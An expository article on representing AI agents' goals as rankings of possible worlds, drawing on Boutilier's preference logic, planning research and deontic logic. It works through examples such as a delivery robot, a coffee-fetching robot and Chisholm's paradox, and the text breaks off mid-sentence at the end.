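# Goals as ranked preferences over possible worlds

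## Yes-or-no goals and what they leave undecided

In artificial intelligence, a goal describes what an agent should bring about. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a delivery robot or a scheduling program. Researchers have mostly treated goals as conditions that an outcome either meets or fails to meet. Ranked preferences are an alternative, in which someone, usually the agent's user or designer, orders all possible outcomes from best to worst. The top outcomes correspond to the outcomes that meet a yes-or-no goal, and the agent uses the rest of the ranking to decide what to aim for when the top ones are out of reach.

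In *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, a 1994 technical report from the University of British Columbia, Boutilier set out a logic for such orders. He took up a complaint about ordinary goals that Wellman and Doyle made in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991). Both works belong to research on planning, in which a program works out its actions before taking them.

### Goals as sets of worlds

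A possible world is a complete way things could turn out. For a planner, "complete" means that every statement on some fixed list of basic statements is either true or false in that world. Suppose the list has two statements, "part A is at location L by 5 PM" and "part B is at location L by 5 PM". Then there are four possible worlds: both parts arrive on time, only A does, only B does, or neither does. Each additional independent statement doubles the number of worlds, so ten give 1,024.

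A proposition is a statement, and logicians identify it with the set of worlds in which it is true. For example, "part A is at L by 5 PM" is the set of two worlds in which A arrives on time, and "both parts are at L by 5 PM" is a set with one member. A binary goal is a proposition that divides the worlds into those that satisfy it and those that do not. In Boutilier's account, the agent achieves the goal by making sure that the actual world is one that satisfies it.

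Classical planning relies on goals of this kind. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, break a planning problem into descriptions of the initial state and the goal states, and a set of operators, which are the actions that can change the state. The planner looks for a plan, typically a sequence of operators, that leads from the initial state to one of the goal states. The usual assumptions are that the initial state is known for certain, every action has a predictable effect, and nothing else changes the world in the meantime. Any plan that ends in a goal state is as good as any other. Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers with clearly defined planning algorithms in the proceedings of three planning conferences (1992, 1994 and 1996), and 55 of them defined success this way.

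Yes-or-no goals have practical advantages. A user can state one in a line. A planner can match it against the effects of the available actions, work backwards from there, and stop searching once it finds a plan that reaches the goal. Wellman and Doyle accept these advantages and regard goals as a useful approximation to preferences, but they object to treating goals as a full description of an agent's purpose.

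### When no goal world is within reach

Boutilier's example is a robot told to make sure that parts A and B are at location L by 5 PM. It cannot find B, or cannot reach L in time. A person in its place would see several sensible options, such as bringing A alone as close to 5 PM as possible, bringing parts C and D as substitutes, or waiting until next week if the deadline is hopeless. The robot's goal does not rank any of these above the others, or above parking in a corridor, because they all lie outside the goal set and the goal does not distinguish between outcomes there.

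The argument behind the example has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent needs guidance in every situation it may meet.
2. In some of those situations, no action open to the agent leads to a goal world.
3. A binary goal treats all worlds outside the goal set as equals.
4. So in those situations the agent gets no guidance from its goal.

A binary goal treats all failures alike by definition, so it gives an agent no guidance when part of the goal becomes unachievable, as does happen. Sometimes the agent needs none. A set of tutorial slides, *Representing, Eliciting, and Reasoning with Preferences*, gives the example of solving a puzzle, where people simply give up when the goal proves unachievable. If a half-solved puzzle is worth nothing, a binary goal describes the situation correctly. But the slides also describe a traveller who cannot get the seat she wants on the morning flight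 to Athens, which is no reason for her to stay at home. Most errands are more like the flight than the puzzle. In an example from Haddawy and Hanks, an agent sent to fetch three books from the library should still bring two if someone has borrowed the third.

The conclusion allows that the robot may still do something useful if its programmer added a rule for the purpose, but that behaviour would come from the rule rather than the goal. A better theory of when to abandon a goal would not be enough either. Goals in planning systems express commitment as well as desire, and Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* analyses the commitment side, including the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. But once the robot has dropped "both parts by 5 PM", it still needs something to replace it.

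A robot given separate goals to deliver A and to deliver B can achieve one even when it cannot achieve both. But *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) shows that the user still cannot express even a strong preference for A alone over B alone if each goal keeps its absolute reading, on which every world that satisfies the goal is at least as good as every world that does not. The goal for A makes a world where only A arrives at least as good as one where only B arrives, and the goal for B implies the reverse, so the two worlds are equally good. The same reasoning applies to any number of logically independent goals and leaves only three grades of outcome: total success, partial success and total failure.

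### When every plan succeeds

Wellman and Doyle's second complaint is that a yes-or-no goal doesn't distinguish among the worlds that satisfy it. They use an old example from the planning literature, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Worlds in which the monkey has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are, how good they are, whether the monkey slips on a peel, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. A planner that considers only the goal may therefore choose a slow and painful route to a few bad bananas when a quick route to a good bunch was available. Many worlds with bananas are also less desirable than many without, but the goal counts any world with bananas as a success, even if the monkey breaks a leg getting them.

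Redrawing the goal to address one of these two complaints worsens the other. Suppose the delivery robot keeps failing, so its owner loosens the goal to "at least one part at L by 5 PM". The robot can now succeed when B is missing, but it can also succeed by bringing A alone when B is on the shelf beside it. Tightening the goal again fixes the second problem and brings back the first. Brafman and Domshlak write in *Preference Handling* that people seldom know in advance what is achievable, so they ask either for something impossible and get nothing, or for too little and get a result that could have been much better. No single line between acceptable and unacceptable worlds avoids this, because the user wants the best available result, which varies with the circumstances.

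### Three ways to keep the binary goal

A defender of binary goals can argue that another part of the system, rather than the goal itself, should handle failure.

The simplest proposal is to ask the user again. The robot reports that B is missing, and the owner replies with a new goal, to bring C and D. This works well where the owner is nearby and failures are rare, and nobody has to think about substitutes until they are needed. But Brafman and Domshlak point out that a goal can't feasibly be revised step by step when an autonomous agent must receive it beforehand, whether the agent is on the web or on Mars. Even with a patient user at hand, the number of alternatives can be enormous, and the user may propose one unachievable goal after another, since C might be missing too. Boutilier raises a related difficulty with methods that measure preferences numerically by questioning the user,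 who must either supply complete information or remain available. He accepts such questioning in decision analysis and medicine, where it is common, but expects many cases in which the answers would be inconvenient or impossible to get.

A user who will not be available can leave a list of backup plans: if A and B cannot both be at L by 5 PM, bring C and D; failing that, bring A alone; failing that, wait until next week. Such a list is enough for the failures its author foresaw. But a list of second and third choices is an incomplete ranking of outcomes, so it no longer defends the binary goal. This list doesn't cover whether the robot should bring A alone at 5 PM or both parts at 5:30, and every new entry raises another such question.

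Filling all the gaps by hand is hopeless in a domain of any size. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) considered a more ambitious scheme, in which an agent looks up what to do in a table of situations. He argued that the table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, so an agent facing problems of interesting size has to do some reasoning on the spot. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts already produce more than a million situations. A short list of backups avoids this growth only by leaving most situations out. A ranking written out world by world would be just as long as the table, so rankings have an advantage here only if a few general statements can fix the order of a great many worlds.

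The third proposal keeps the goal but has the planner look for the plan most likely to achieve it, rather than one certain to achieve it. This is an improvement because it drops the assumption that actions have predictable effects and lets the planner choose among plans when none is guaranteed to succeed. In some settings it is nearly right. Wellman and Doyle mention chess, where a program can evaluate a mid-game position by the probability of winning from it.

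What the proposal assumes about the user's preferences can be stated exactly. Let a utility function U assign each world a number that measures how good it is. The expected utility of a plan is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability that the plan leads to that world:

EU(plan) = Σ U(w) · Pr(w | plan), summed over all worlds w.

Now suppose U takes just two values, a high value h for every world in the goal set G and a low value l for every world outside it. The sum collapses to

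EU(plan) = l + (h − l) · Pr(G | plan),

which rises and falls with the probability of success. For such a user, the likeliest plan to succeed is always the best plan. Haddawy and Hanks showed that the converse holds as well: two-valued functions of this kind are the only ones for which a higher probability of success guarantees a higher expected utility, whatever the plans.

So maximising the probability of success still treats the goal as binary. Suppose the robot can take one of two routes. The first gives it a 10% chance of delivering both parts on time and a 90% chance of delivering nothing. The second gives it a 9% chance of delivering both and a 91% chance of delivering A alone. The rule selects the first route because its probability of success is one percentage point higher. But if the owner values both parts at 1, A alone at 0.5 and nothing at 0, the first route has an expected utility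 of 0.10 and the second 0.545. If B is lost for good, every plan has zero probability of success, so the rule can't rank them. The rule can fail even in chess, since a player who cares only about the probability of winning has no reason to play for a draw when she can no longer win.

A yes-or-no goal sorts outcomes into only two classes, so it also cannot distinguish disasters from other failures. Some standards that one might set for a robot need that distinction. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) mentions, for example, reaching a goal state with sufficient probability while almost certainly avoiding "disastrous" states.

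### When the goal is reachable and unwelcome

A goal can also fail when it is achievable but circumstances make it undesirable. Boutilier's example is a supplier who generally wants parts to reach customers within 24 hours, but not when a customer's account is past due, unless that customer is important enough. If the parts are in stock and the route is clear, a planner with the goal "parts delivered within 24 hours" will find a plan and carry it out, even when the supplier would not want the delivery made. This is in one respect more dangerous than an unachievable goal, because the planner logs the unwanted delivery as a success instead of reporting that it has no plan.

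Huang, Masuch and Polos (1996), in *A preference logic for rational actions*, attribute the difficulty to people typically stating goals without context, even though goals typically depend on it. This suggests keeping goals binary but writing the context into them. Wellman and Doyle consider this for the goal of wearing a raincoat, which one wants to do only in the rain. The goal can become "if I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat". Likewise, the supplier could ask for delivery to customers who have paid or who are important, and to no one else. Each revised goal still defines a single set of acceptable worlds, which a planner can use without modification.

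The past-due account is therefore a weaker objection to binary goals than the missing part. An author who thinks of the exceptions can draw the goal set correctly, though this becomes tedious when exceptions have their own exceptions. But no goal set can make the robot settle for A alone only when it has to. Even the corrected goal treats a world in which the customer has paid and has the parts as no better than one in which the customer owes money and the parts stay in the warehouse. The supplier surely prefers the first, but a robot that could bring it about by sending a payment reminder would have no reason to send one.

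## What a ranking of possible worlds is

A ranking orders all possible worlds from best to worst and allows ties. The delivery robot's owner might rank the world in which both parts arrive on time first, then the one with only part A, then the one with only part B, and last the one with neither. If part B goes missing, only the worlds with part A alone and with neither part remain possible, and the robot can infer from the ranking that its owner prefers A to nothing. The ranking also places A alone above B alone. Doyle and colleagues showed that two separate goals in their absolute reading cannot express this preference.

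### The ordering and its levels

Boutilier writes the ordering as a relation ≤ between worlds, where v ≤ w means that v is at least as good as w. Lower therefore means better. This reverses everyday usage, but AI logics customarily treat the minimal worlds as the preferred ones, and places in a race work the same way. The relation has to satisfy two conditions:

- Any two worlds are comparable: v ≤ w, or w ≤ v, or both.
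- The relation is transitive: if u ≤ v and v ≤ w, then u ≤ w.

Logicians call such a relation a total preorder. If v ≤ w and w ≤ v both hold, the two worlds tie. If only v ≤ w holds, v is strictly better, written v < w. A level is a set of worlds that all tie with one another and with no others. The two conditions guarantee that the levels form a single line, so we can number them, starting with 0 for the best. The ranking of the four delivery worlds has four levels with one world in each.

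For most purposes Boutilier also assumes that the list of basic statements is finite and that two worlds which agree on every statement are the same world. There are then finitely many worlds, so there is always a best level. These assumptions also make the ranking depend only on the listed statements, so if a user cares whether her coffee is hot, the list needs a statement about its temperature. Wellman and Doyle similarly require the set of outcomes to distinguish all the consequences that the agent cares about and might affect.

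A binary goal is a ranking with two levels. Worlds in the goal set are at level 0, and all other worlds are at level 1. Level 0 of any ranking is also a set of worlds, so it defines a binary goal, and an agent that can always reach level 0 doesn't need the rest of the ranking. But two-level rankings are a small minority. There are 75 ways to rank four worlds with ties allowed, and only 14 of them have exactly two levels. For eight worlds, only 254 of the 545,835 possible rankings do.

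Neither condition on the ordering is trivial. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers, a dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps until her money runs out. The argument rests on the disputable assumption that there is always some sum she would pay for the next exchange. An agent that needs a fallback has a more direct reason to avoid circular preferences, because no option in a circle is the best one to aim for.

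Transitivity is harder to accept for ties. The same encyclopedia entry describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems to tie with the next, yet a person may clearly prefer the unsweetened first cup to the syrupy last one. A ranking cannot represent this, because it must place a boundary somewhere between two cups that taste the same. This is probably tolerable for a designer, since a slightly arbitrary boundary does little damage when the worlds on either side of it are nearly equal in value.

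Comparability is the more demanding condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a person who must choose one of five objects and knows which she likes best has no need to rank the other four, as long as her favourite is available. If it isn't, the order of the other four matters, but she may have no view about it. Sometimes a little thought would supply one. In other cases she could settle on any of several rankings, or could not settle on one at all. The entry's example of the last case is someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

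Ranking two outcomes as tied misdescribes the attitude of someone who finds them incomparable. In a ranking, anything strictly better than one of two tied worlds is also strictly better than the other. So if losing the pyramids tied with losing the panda, sparing a single minor tomb at Giza would make losing the pyramids preferable. Someone who finds the two losses incomparable would still have no preference if one tomb were spared. A ranking cannot represent incomparable outcomes, so whoever builds one must either decide which outcome is better or treat them as tied even though they are not.

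### The best worlds in which something is true

Once part B is missing, the robot should find the best of the worlds in which part B does not arrive. For any proposition A, the A-worlds are the worlds in which A is true. Boutilier writes min(A) for the best A-worlds, those to which no other A-world is strictly preferable. They do not have to be at level 0. In the delivery ranking, the best world without part B is the one in which only part A arrives, at level 1, and the best world without part A is at level 2.

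Four kinds of preference statement describe a ranking in terms of its better and worse worlds:

- Conditional preference, I(B|A): B is true in all of the best A-worlds. It reads "if A, then ideally B".
- Toleration, T(B|A): B is true in at least one of the best A-worlds. It reads "if A, then B is acceptable".
- Comparison of two propositions, A ≤ B: the best A-worlds are at least as good as the best B-worlds. It reads "A at its best is at least as good as B at its best".
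- Strict preference for C: every C-world ranks above every world in which C is false. It reads "C at all costs".

An unconditional preference, I(B), holds when B is true in every world at level 0. This is the old notion of a goal. A conditional preference resembles the instruction "if A, do B", but only when the agent cannot control A. Making B true may also not be enough to reach one of the best A-worlds, because other preferences can apply in the same circumstances.

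The idea of looking at the best A-worlds comes from the logic of obligation. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* traces it to Danielsson (1968) and Hansson (1969), in which "B is obligatory, given A" is true whenever all the best A-worlds are B-worlds. Boutilier acknowledges the similarity and allows the ordering to represent moral norms or a legal code as well as a user's wishes. His formal definition also covers cases with no best A-world, which can arise if there are infinitely many worlds, as when every pile of bananas could be one banana larger. It requires only that B be true in some A-world and in every A-world at least as good as that one. When best A-worlds exist, this is equivalent to B being true in all of them. If A is impossible, I(B|A) holds trivially for every B.

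The user tolerates B given A, written T(B|A), when she does not prefer not-B given A, that is, when I(not-B|A) is false. If A is possible, there are exactly three cases: she wants B, she wants not-B, or she tolerates both and so has no preference about B given A. She cannot want both B and not-B given A, because the best A-worlds would have to make both true.

Comparing propositions by their best worlds is optimistic because it ignores how bad the other worlds might be. Boutilier contrasts it with Richard Jeffrey's method, which compares the expected utility of all the A-worlds with that of all the B-worlds. Jeffrey's method takes the bad cases into account, but it needs numbers for both value and probability, while comparing best worlds needs only the order. When A is compatible with both B and not-B, the conditional preference I(B|A) is true exactly when the best worlds with A and B rank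 strictly above the best worlds with A and not-B.

Strict preference is much stronger. Boutilier's example is a customer whose deliveries must be on time whatever else happens. Every world with a late delivery to that customer ranks below every world without one, even if delivering on time to that customer keeps every other customer waiting. The agent still has to rank the late worlds against each other, because events outside its control may make the delivery late.

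A single ranking can contain very few strict preferences. A proposition can be strictly preferred only if it is true in every world down to some level of the ranking and false in every world below that level. A supplier with two customers therefore cannot have one strict preference for delivering to the first on time and another for delivering to the second on time, for much the same reason that two absolute goals cannot express a preference for part A alone over part B alone. The supplier has to put one customer first or adopt weaker preferences.

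### Coffee, tea and a late night

Boutilier illustrates conditional preferences with a robot that fetches drinks. Let C mean that the user gets coffee, and let not-C mean that she gets tea. D means that there is a delay for coffee, because the urn is empty, and L means that it is late at night. Her preferences are:

1. I(C): she wants coffee.
2. I(not-C|D): if there is a delay for coffee, she wants tea.
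3. I(C|D and L): if there is a delay and it is late at night, she wants coffee after all, despite the wait.

Three basic statements give eight possible worlds. More than one ranking of these worlds makes all three preferences true. The ranking below places each world as high as the preferences allow, which is a standard way of filling in what the user has not said.

| Level | Drink | Delay for coffee (D) | Late at night (L) |
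|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | coffee | no | no |
| 0 | coffee | no | yes |
| 1 | tea | no | no |
| 1 | tea | no | yes |
| 1 | tea | yes | no |
| 2 | coffee | yes | no |
| 2 | coffee | yes | yes |
| 3 | tea | yes | yes |

The first preference, I(C), holds because the user has coffee in both of the best worlds, which are at level 0. The second, I(not-C|D), concerns only the four worlds with a delay. Their levels are 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the preference holds because the user has tea in the one at level 1. The third, I(C|D and L), concerns only the two worlds with both a delay and a late hour. It holds because the world with coffee is at level 2 and the world with tea is at level 3.

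As statements about a ranking, the preferences are consistent because each concerns the best worlds of a different set. The best worlds overall contain no delay, so the second preference doesn't conflict with the first. The best worlds with a delay are not late at night, so the third doesn't conflict with the second. If the preferences were plain rules about what to bring, the first two would conflict whenever there was a delay, because the first would require coffee and the second would forbid it.

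The robot can choose the drink but not the hour or the delay. It keeps the rows that match its circumstances and picks the highest:

- With no delay, it brings coffee, at any hour. If it cannot bring coffee for some other reason, tea is the fallback, at level 1.
- With a delay earlier in the day, level 0 is out of reach and the fallback is tea, at level 1. If there is no tea, the robot waits for the coffee, at level 2.
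- With a delay late at night, levels 0 and 1 are both out of reach. The fallback is the delayed coffee, at level 2, and tea is the last resort.

Tea is second best on one occasion, the best available on another and the worst on a third. No single ranking of the two drinks fits all three.

The three preferences also imply things the user never stated. One is I(not-D), meaning that ideally there is no delay. Suppose some world at level 0 contained a delay. It would then be one of the best worlds with a delay, so by the second preference she would have tea in it. This contradicts the first preference, by which she has coffee in every world at level 0. A similar argument shows that if there is a delay, it would ideally not be late at night. She would probably agree with the first conclusion at once, but the second may surprise her. Checking such conclusions is one way to find out whether she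 has stated her preferences correctly.

Whether this user prefers coffee to tea depends on what "prefers" means. She prefers coffee if we compare only the best worlds, since the best coffee world is at level 0 and the best tea world is at level 1. She does not strictly prefer coffee, because she would rather have prompt tea than delayed coffee. She also does not prefer coffee all else being equal, which is how Wellman and Doyle define a goal. Their definition requires that changing tea to coffee, with everything else the same, never makes a world worse. The change is an improvement in three of the four combinations of delay and hour, but it makes things worse when there is a delay and it is not late. A user who tells a robot "I prefer coffee" could mean any of these, so a designer has to decide which one the robot should assume.

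### Utilities, backup plans and partial success

In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished preferences between states of affairs from preferences over means, and qualitative preference from measurable value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists both distinctions among those that shaped later work in the field. A ranking of worlds is a qualitative preference between states of affairs, so it differs from a utility function, which measures value, and from a list of backup plans, which orders means.

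A ranking only puts possible worlds in order, while a utility function also represents how much better one world is than another. The level numbers in the table only label positions, so any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well. For example, utilities of 100, 99, 1 and 0 for the four levels would fit every row of the table and make prompt tea nearly as good as prompt coffee. Utilities of 100, 2, 1 and 0 would also fit every row, but would make prompt tea hardly better than the worst drink.

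A ranking has no zero point either. As Boutilier notes, its outcomes are better or worse than one another but never good or bad on their own. The bottom level could be a catastrophe or a mild disappointment. Doing nothing also has no special status. For the robot to leave the user alone when it should, the list therefore needs a statement that is true when she gets no drink, and the resulting worlds need places in the ranking like any others.

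Because a ranking leaves out distances, the user has fewer questions to answer. To measure utilities, an analyst typically asks her which gambles she would accept in exchange for which certain outcomes, such as whether she would give up a sure cup of tea for an even chance of prompt coffee or none. Boutilier points out that a complete calibration takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds, which is eight for the drinks alone. Users can usually say that they would rather have tea than wait, and a ranking can use that answer directly.

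A list of backup plans also differs from a ranking because it orders actions rather than outcomes. A robot told "Bring coffee; failing that, bring tea" will wait at an empty urn in the afternoon. If the order is reversed, it will bring tea even when fresh coffee is ready. Adding conditions about delays and hours can fix the list, but each condition restates part of the ranking. Wellman and Doyle show how an order of plans follows from an order of outcomes when the effects of actions are predictable. In a given situation, one plan is at least as good as another if the world it leads to is at least as good. The order of the plans therefore changes with the situation without any change to the order of the worlds. If someone installs a second urn next door, the robot has a new plan to consider, but its user does not have to revise her preferences.

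Lists of plans have an advantage in speed. In work on intelligent agent systems, Thangarajah and his co-authors distinguish a declarative side of goals, which describes the state the agent seeks, from a procedural side, which consists of plans for achieving it. They argue that an agent needs the description to reason about its goals and the plans to achieve them efficiently in a changing environment. A ranking is entirely declarative, so an agent that uses one still has to work out which worlds it can reach and how.

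People often assume that an agent that cannot achieve a whole goal should achieve as much of it as possible. This idea, partial satisfaction, looks like a ranking but comes from the wording of the goal. *A Logical Study of Partial Entailment* (Zhou and Zhang, 2014) gives the example of Laura, who wants milk and cereal for breakfast, but the menu offers milk alone, milk with bread, or bread alone. Her goal has two parts, "milk" and "cereal", and an action is a reasonable candidate if it makes at least one of them true. Under the strictest of the paper's three definitions, only milk alone qualifies, because bread has nothing to do with the goal. A looser definition also allows milk with bread. The loosest would even allow an action that gets Laura milk but rules out cereal, though bread alone fails under all three.

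In many cases this gives the same answer as a ranking. If Laura ranks milk and cereal first, then milk alone, then cereal alone, then nothing, she should take the milk if she can't have both. But Zhou and Zhang also consider a Laura who ranks milk and cereal first, nothing second, milk alone third and cereal alone last. Milk alone still counts as a reasonable candidate because it satisfies part of her goal, although she would rather go without breakfast. Preferences like this are not unusual. Someone who wants to replace an old boiler in January would much rather leave it in place than take it out and not fit a new one. An agent that looks only at the parts of the goal "old boiler out and new boiler in" cannot tell that half the job is worse than none.

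Measuring partial satisfaction also misses good fallbacks that are not part of the goal. A robot whose goal is to bring coffee doesn't partly satisfy it by bringing tea. Likewise, if the goal is "A and B at location L by 5 PM", delivering substitute parts C and D doesn't partly satisfy it, and neither does delivering A and B at 5:30. A ranking can place each of these outcomes wherever the user wants.

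Partial satisfaction has the advantage of needing no information beyond the goal itself. Zhou and Zhang argue that full preferences are hard to obtain from people and hard to represent, and they put the amount of extra information at "double exponential" in the size of the goal. That overstates how much information a single ranking needs. A goal with n independent parts has 2ⁿ combinations of parts achieved and missed, and a ranking can list them in order. The number of different rankings a user might have is what grows doubly exponentially. But a list of 2ⁿ entries soon becomes too long to write by hand, so the objection still applies unless a few general preferences, like the three about coffee, can determine the whole order. Zhou and Zhang present partial satisfaction as only one possible approach, and they leave open which of several partly successful actions an agent should choose.

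### Ties and gaps

On Boutilier's account, an agent behaves correctly if it brings about one of the best worlds consistent with its circumstances. If several worlds tie for best, the agent may choose any of them. Ties never affect the robot's choice of drink in the table, because coffee and tea are at different levels in every combination of delay and hour. In another of Boutilier's examples, the robot can bring coffee, tea or both. The user prefers tea on a rainy day, but a world in which she gets both drinks ties with one in which she gets only tea, so the robot makes no mistake by bringing both. If she minds, she can add that she wants exactly one of the two, or the designer can have the robot choose the option that takes the fewest actions.

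The ranking does not show whether the user ever thought about getting two cups. A tie can mean that she considered two worlds and found them equally good, or that nothing she said distinguishes them. In the table for the coffee example, delayed coffee ranks the same late at night as in the afternoon. She never said the two were equally good. They tie because the rule places each world as high as her stated preferences allow.

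The ranking also does not specify how much worse one level is than the next. The robot does not need this information if it knows whether there is a delay and which drinks it can bring, because it then picks the best world it can achieve. But if it has to choose in the afternoon before it knows about the delay, tea is certain to lead to level 1, while coffee may lead to level 0 or level 2. The order of the levels does not determine which drink is the better choice.

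## Preferences for when the best is already lost

Logicians working in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, were ranking second-best outcomes 25 years before Boutilier applied the idea to goals. They needed rankings because people break their duties. A driver should not damage other people's property, but a driver who does should pay for the repair. Philosophers call the duty to pay a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after someone has broken another duty. Similarly, a robot should bring tea when the coffee urn is empty, although in that case nobody has broken a duty.

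### Arabella's train ticket

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that the deontic logic of his day could not handle such duties. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, retell his puzzle with a woman called Arabella:

1. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother.
2. If she buys the ticket, she ought to call to say that she is coming.
3. If she does not buy the ticket, she ought not to call to say that she is coming.
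4. She does not buy the ticket.

The four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from another. Standard deontic logic cannot represent them as both consistent and independent. It has a single operator, "it ought to be that", and an ordinary "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its condition is false. Suppose we write statement 2 as "it ought to be that, if she buys the ticket, she calls" and statement 3 as "if she does not buy the ticket, it ought to be that she does not call". Then 1 and 2 imply that she ought to call, while 3 and 4 imply that she ought not to, which is a contradiction in this logic.

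Moving the "ought" removes the contradiction but makes one of the statements redundant. "If she buys the ticket, it ought to be that she calls" follows from the fact that she doesn't buy it. "It ought to be that, if she does not buy the ticket, she does not call" follows from her duty to buy it.

Most logicians responded by treating "B is obligatory, given A" as a basic notion with two places, one for the duty and one for the circumstances. Hansson's 1969 rule gave this notion a meaning by requiring that all the best A-worlds be B-worlds. David Lewis developed several logics of the same kind, and Spohn's *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic* (1975) supplied axioms for Hansson's version. The rule is still used, for example in *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023).

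The same rule defines Boutilier's conditional preference, I(B|A). In *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, Boutilier proved that a statement built from conditional preferences is a theorem of his logic if and only if the corresponding statement about obligations is valid in Hansson's semantics. Hansson assumes that there are always best A-worlds when A is possible, and Boutilier does not, but the same statements are valid either way. Boutilier's logic is also equivalent to one of Lewis's. Duties and preferences therefore differ only in what the ranking measures, and any objection to the logic of one applies to the logic of the other.

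For Arabella, the first three statements become I(ticket), I(call|ticket) and I(no call|no ticket). They put three of the four possible worlds in a fixed order, from best to worst:

- She buys the ticket and calls.
- She does not buy the ticket and does not call.
- She does not buy the ticket but calls anyway, so her grandmother waits for a visitor who never comes.

In the fourth world, she buys the ticket and arrives unannounced. This world must rank below the one where she buys the ticket and calls, but the statements do not otherwise fix its place. Five rankings satisfy all three statements, and they differ only in where they place the fourth world.

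All five support two conclusions that sound contradictory but are compatible, because, as with the coffee preferences, they concern the best worlds of different sets. The first is that ideally she calls, I(call). By statement 1 she has a ticket in every world at level 0, so these are also the best worlds with a ticket, and by statement 2 she calls in them. The second is that, as things are, she should not call. She has no ticket, so only the two worlds without one remain, and in the better of them she doesn't call. The preference for buying the ticket still holds in the ranking after she has failed to buy it, so one can still say that she broke a duty.

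### From a conditional preference to a decision

Someone reasoning in everyday terms would conclude more directly that Arabella ought not to call, because she ought not to call if she does not buy the ticket, and she does not buy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this pattern factual detachment. In Boutilier's notation, we infer I(B) from I(B|A) and A. This inference is not valid in his logic or in Hansson's, because I(B) describes the worlds at level 0, and what actually happens does not change which worlds those are.

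Loewer and Belzer consider this a serious gap. When we say that Arabella ought to buy a ticket, we mean that she has an obligation in this world, where people have already done many things they shouldn't have. What she does in a perfect world may be irrelevant. They conclude that Lewis's logic is at best incomplete, because it cannot express actual obligations or derive them from conditional ones. This matters for robots too, because a user who states conditional preferences wants the robot to work out what to do now.

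But a logic that simply adds factual detachment can no longer express exceptions. Suppose a user wants to have her umbrella if it rains, but wants to be without it if she also drives to work. One day it rains and she drives. Factual detachment yields "ideally she has her umbrella" from her general preference and "ideally she does not" from the exception. No nonempty ranking of worlds can satisfy both, so her preferences become inconsistent whenever the exception applies.

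Loewer and Belzer accept that a conditional duty does not always become an actual duty when its condition is met. They cite the Riggs case, in which a man stood to inherit under his grandfather's valid will but had murdered his grandfather. A valid will is a reason to let the heir inherit, but the court ruled against him because nobody should profit from his own wrongdoing. Loewer and Belzer also examine a logic by Azizah al-Hibri that includes factual detachment. It avoids contradiction in Arabella's case only by blocking the inference that she should call from the premises that she should buy a ticket and that she should call if she buys one. It therefore implies that she never had an actual duty to call, even while she could still have bought the ticket.

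Boutilier instead puts the known facts into the condition. The agent collects everything it knows into one statement K and asks what is true in all of the best K-worlds. If it knows only that it is raining, the umbrella comes along, but if it also knows that the user is driving, K becomes "it is raining and she is driving" and the umbrella stays at home. The general preference and its exception are both still true of the ranking, and the agent applies the one that fits what it knows. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) had already drawn a similar lesson from the puzzle, that what we ought to do depends on "the best world we can 'get to' from this world".

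The substitute answers most of the objection because it produces advice for the actual situation. Loewer and Belzer's own remedy is similar. They add time to Lewis's ranking and define an actual obligation as a duty to bring about one of the best courses of events still possible. While Arabella can still buy the ticket, she ought to buy it and to call. Once she no longer can, she ought not to call. Later work also supports Boutilier on factual detachment itself. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) describes its failure as one of the two main formal features expected of conditionals with exceptions.

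A fact can be known without being settled. Loewer and Belzer imagine that Arabella is not going to call, although she still could, and that visiting unannounced is worse than not visiting at all. If we put "she does not call" into K, she buys no ticket in the best remaining world, so we would have to advise her against buying one. This is bad advice, because she should buy the ticket and call. An agent that treats its own predicted lapse as fixed can excuse itself from other duties in the same way. Boutilier's reading of I(B|A) already requires A to be fixed or beyond the agent's control, and his later definition of goals keeps only the known facts that the agent cannot influence.

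Any new fact can also block a conclusion, even an irrelevant one. Suppose it is raining when Arabella fails to buy the ticket. Her preference not to call describes the best worlds without a ticket, and it may be dry in all of those. Her stated preferences therefore allow a ranking in which she should call if it rains. The logic permits this because it gives up a second law that *Dyadic obligations* mentions, by which a preference given A would also hold given A and anything else. That law would rule out exceptions. Loewer and Belzer deal with irrelevant facts by adding a premise that the known facts are "ethically sufficient", meaning that no further fact would change the verdict. Boutilier instead fills in the ranking by placing every world as high as possible, as in the coffee example. Arabella should then not call, even if it rains.

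### What "I want my umbrella" can mean

Turning a user's sentences into a ranking can introduce a preference she never stated. In the umbrella example, her two preferences, I(umbrella|rain) and I(no umbrella|rain and driving), together imply that she would ideally walk when it rains. If she drove in one of the best rainy worlds, that world would also be among the best worlds with rain and driving, so she would have no umbrella in it, which contradicts her first preference.

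Yet she may well prefer to drive in the rain. If she says so, her stated preferences become inconsistent, and Boutilier blames the general statement about the umbrella. In the best rainy worlds she is in the car without an umbrella, so I(umbrella|rain) is false. Her actual preference is I(umbrella|rain and walking).

All the same, nobody would find it odd for someone who likes driving in the rain to say "I want my umbrella if it's raining". Boutilier's explanation is that she usually cannot drive, so she is talking about the rainy days she expects, when she will be on foot. He distinguishes such expected preferences from ideal and strict ones. The three meanings lead to different behaviour if the robot can fetch both the car and the umbrella and learns one wet morning that the car is free:

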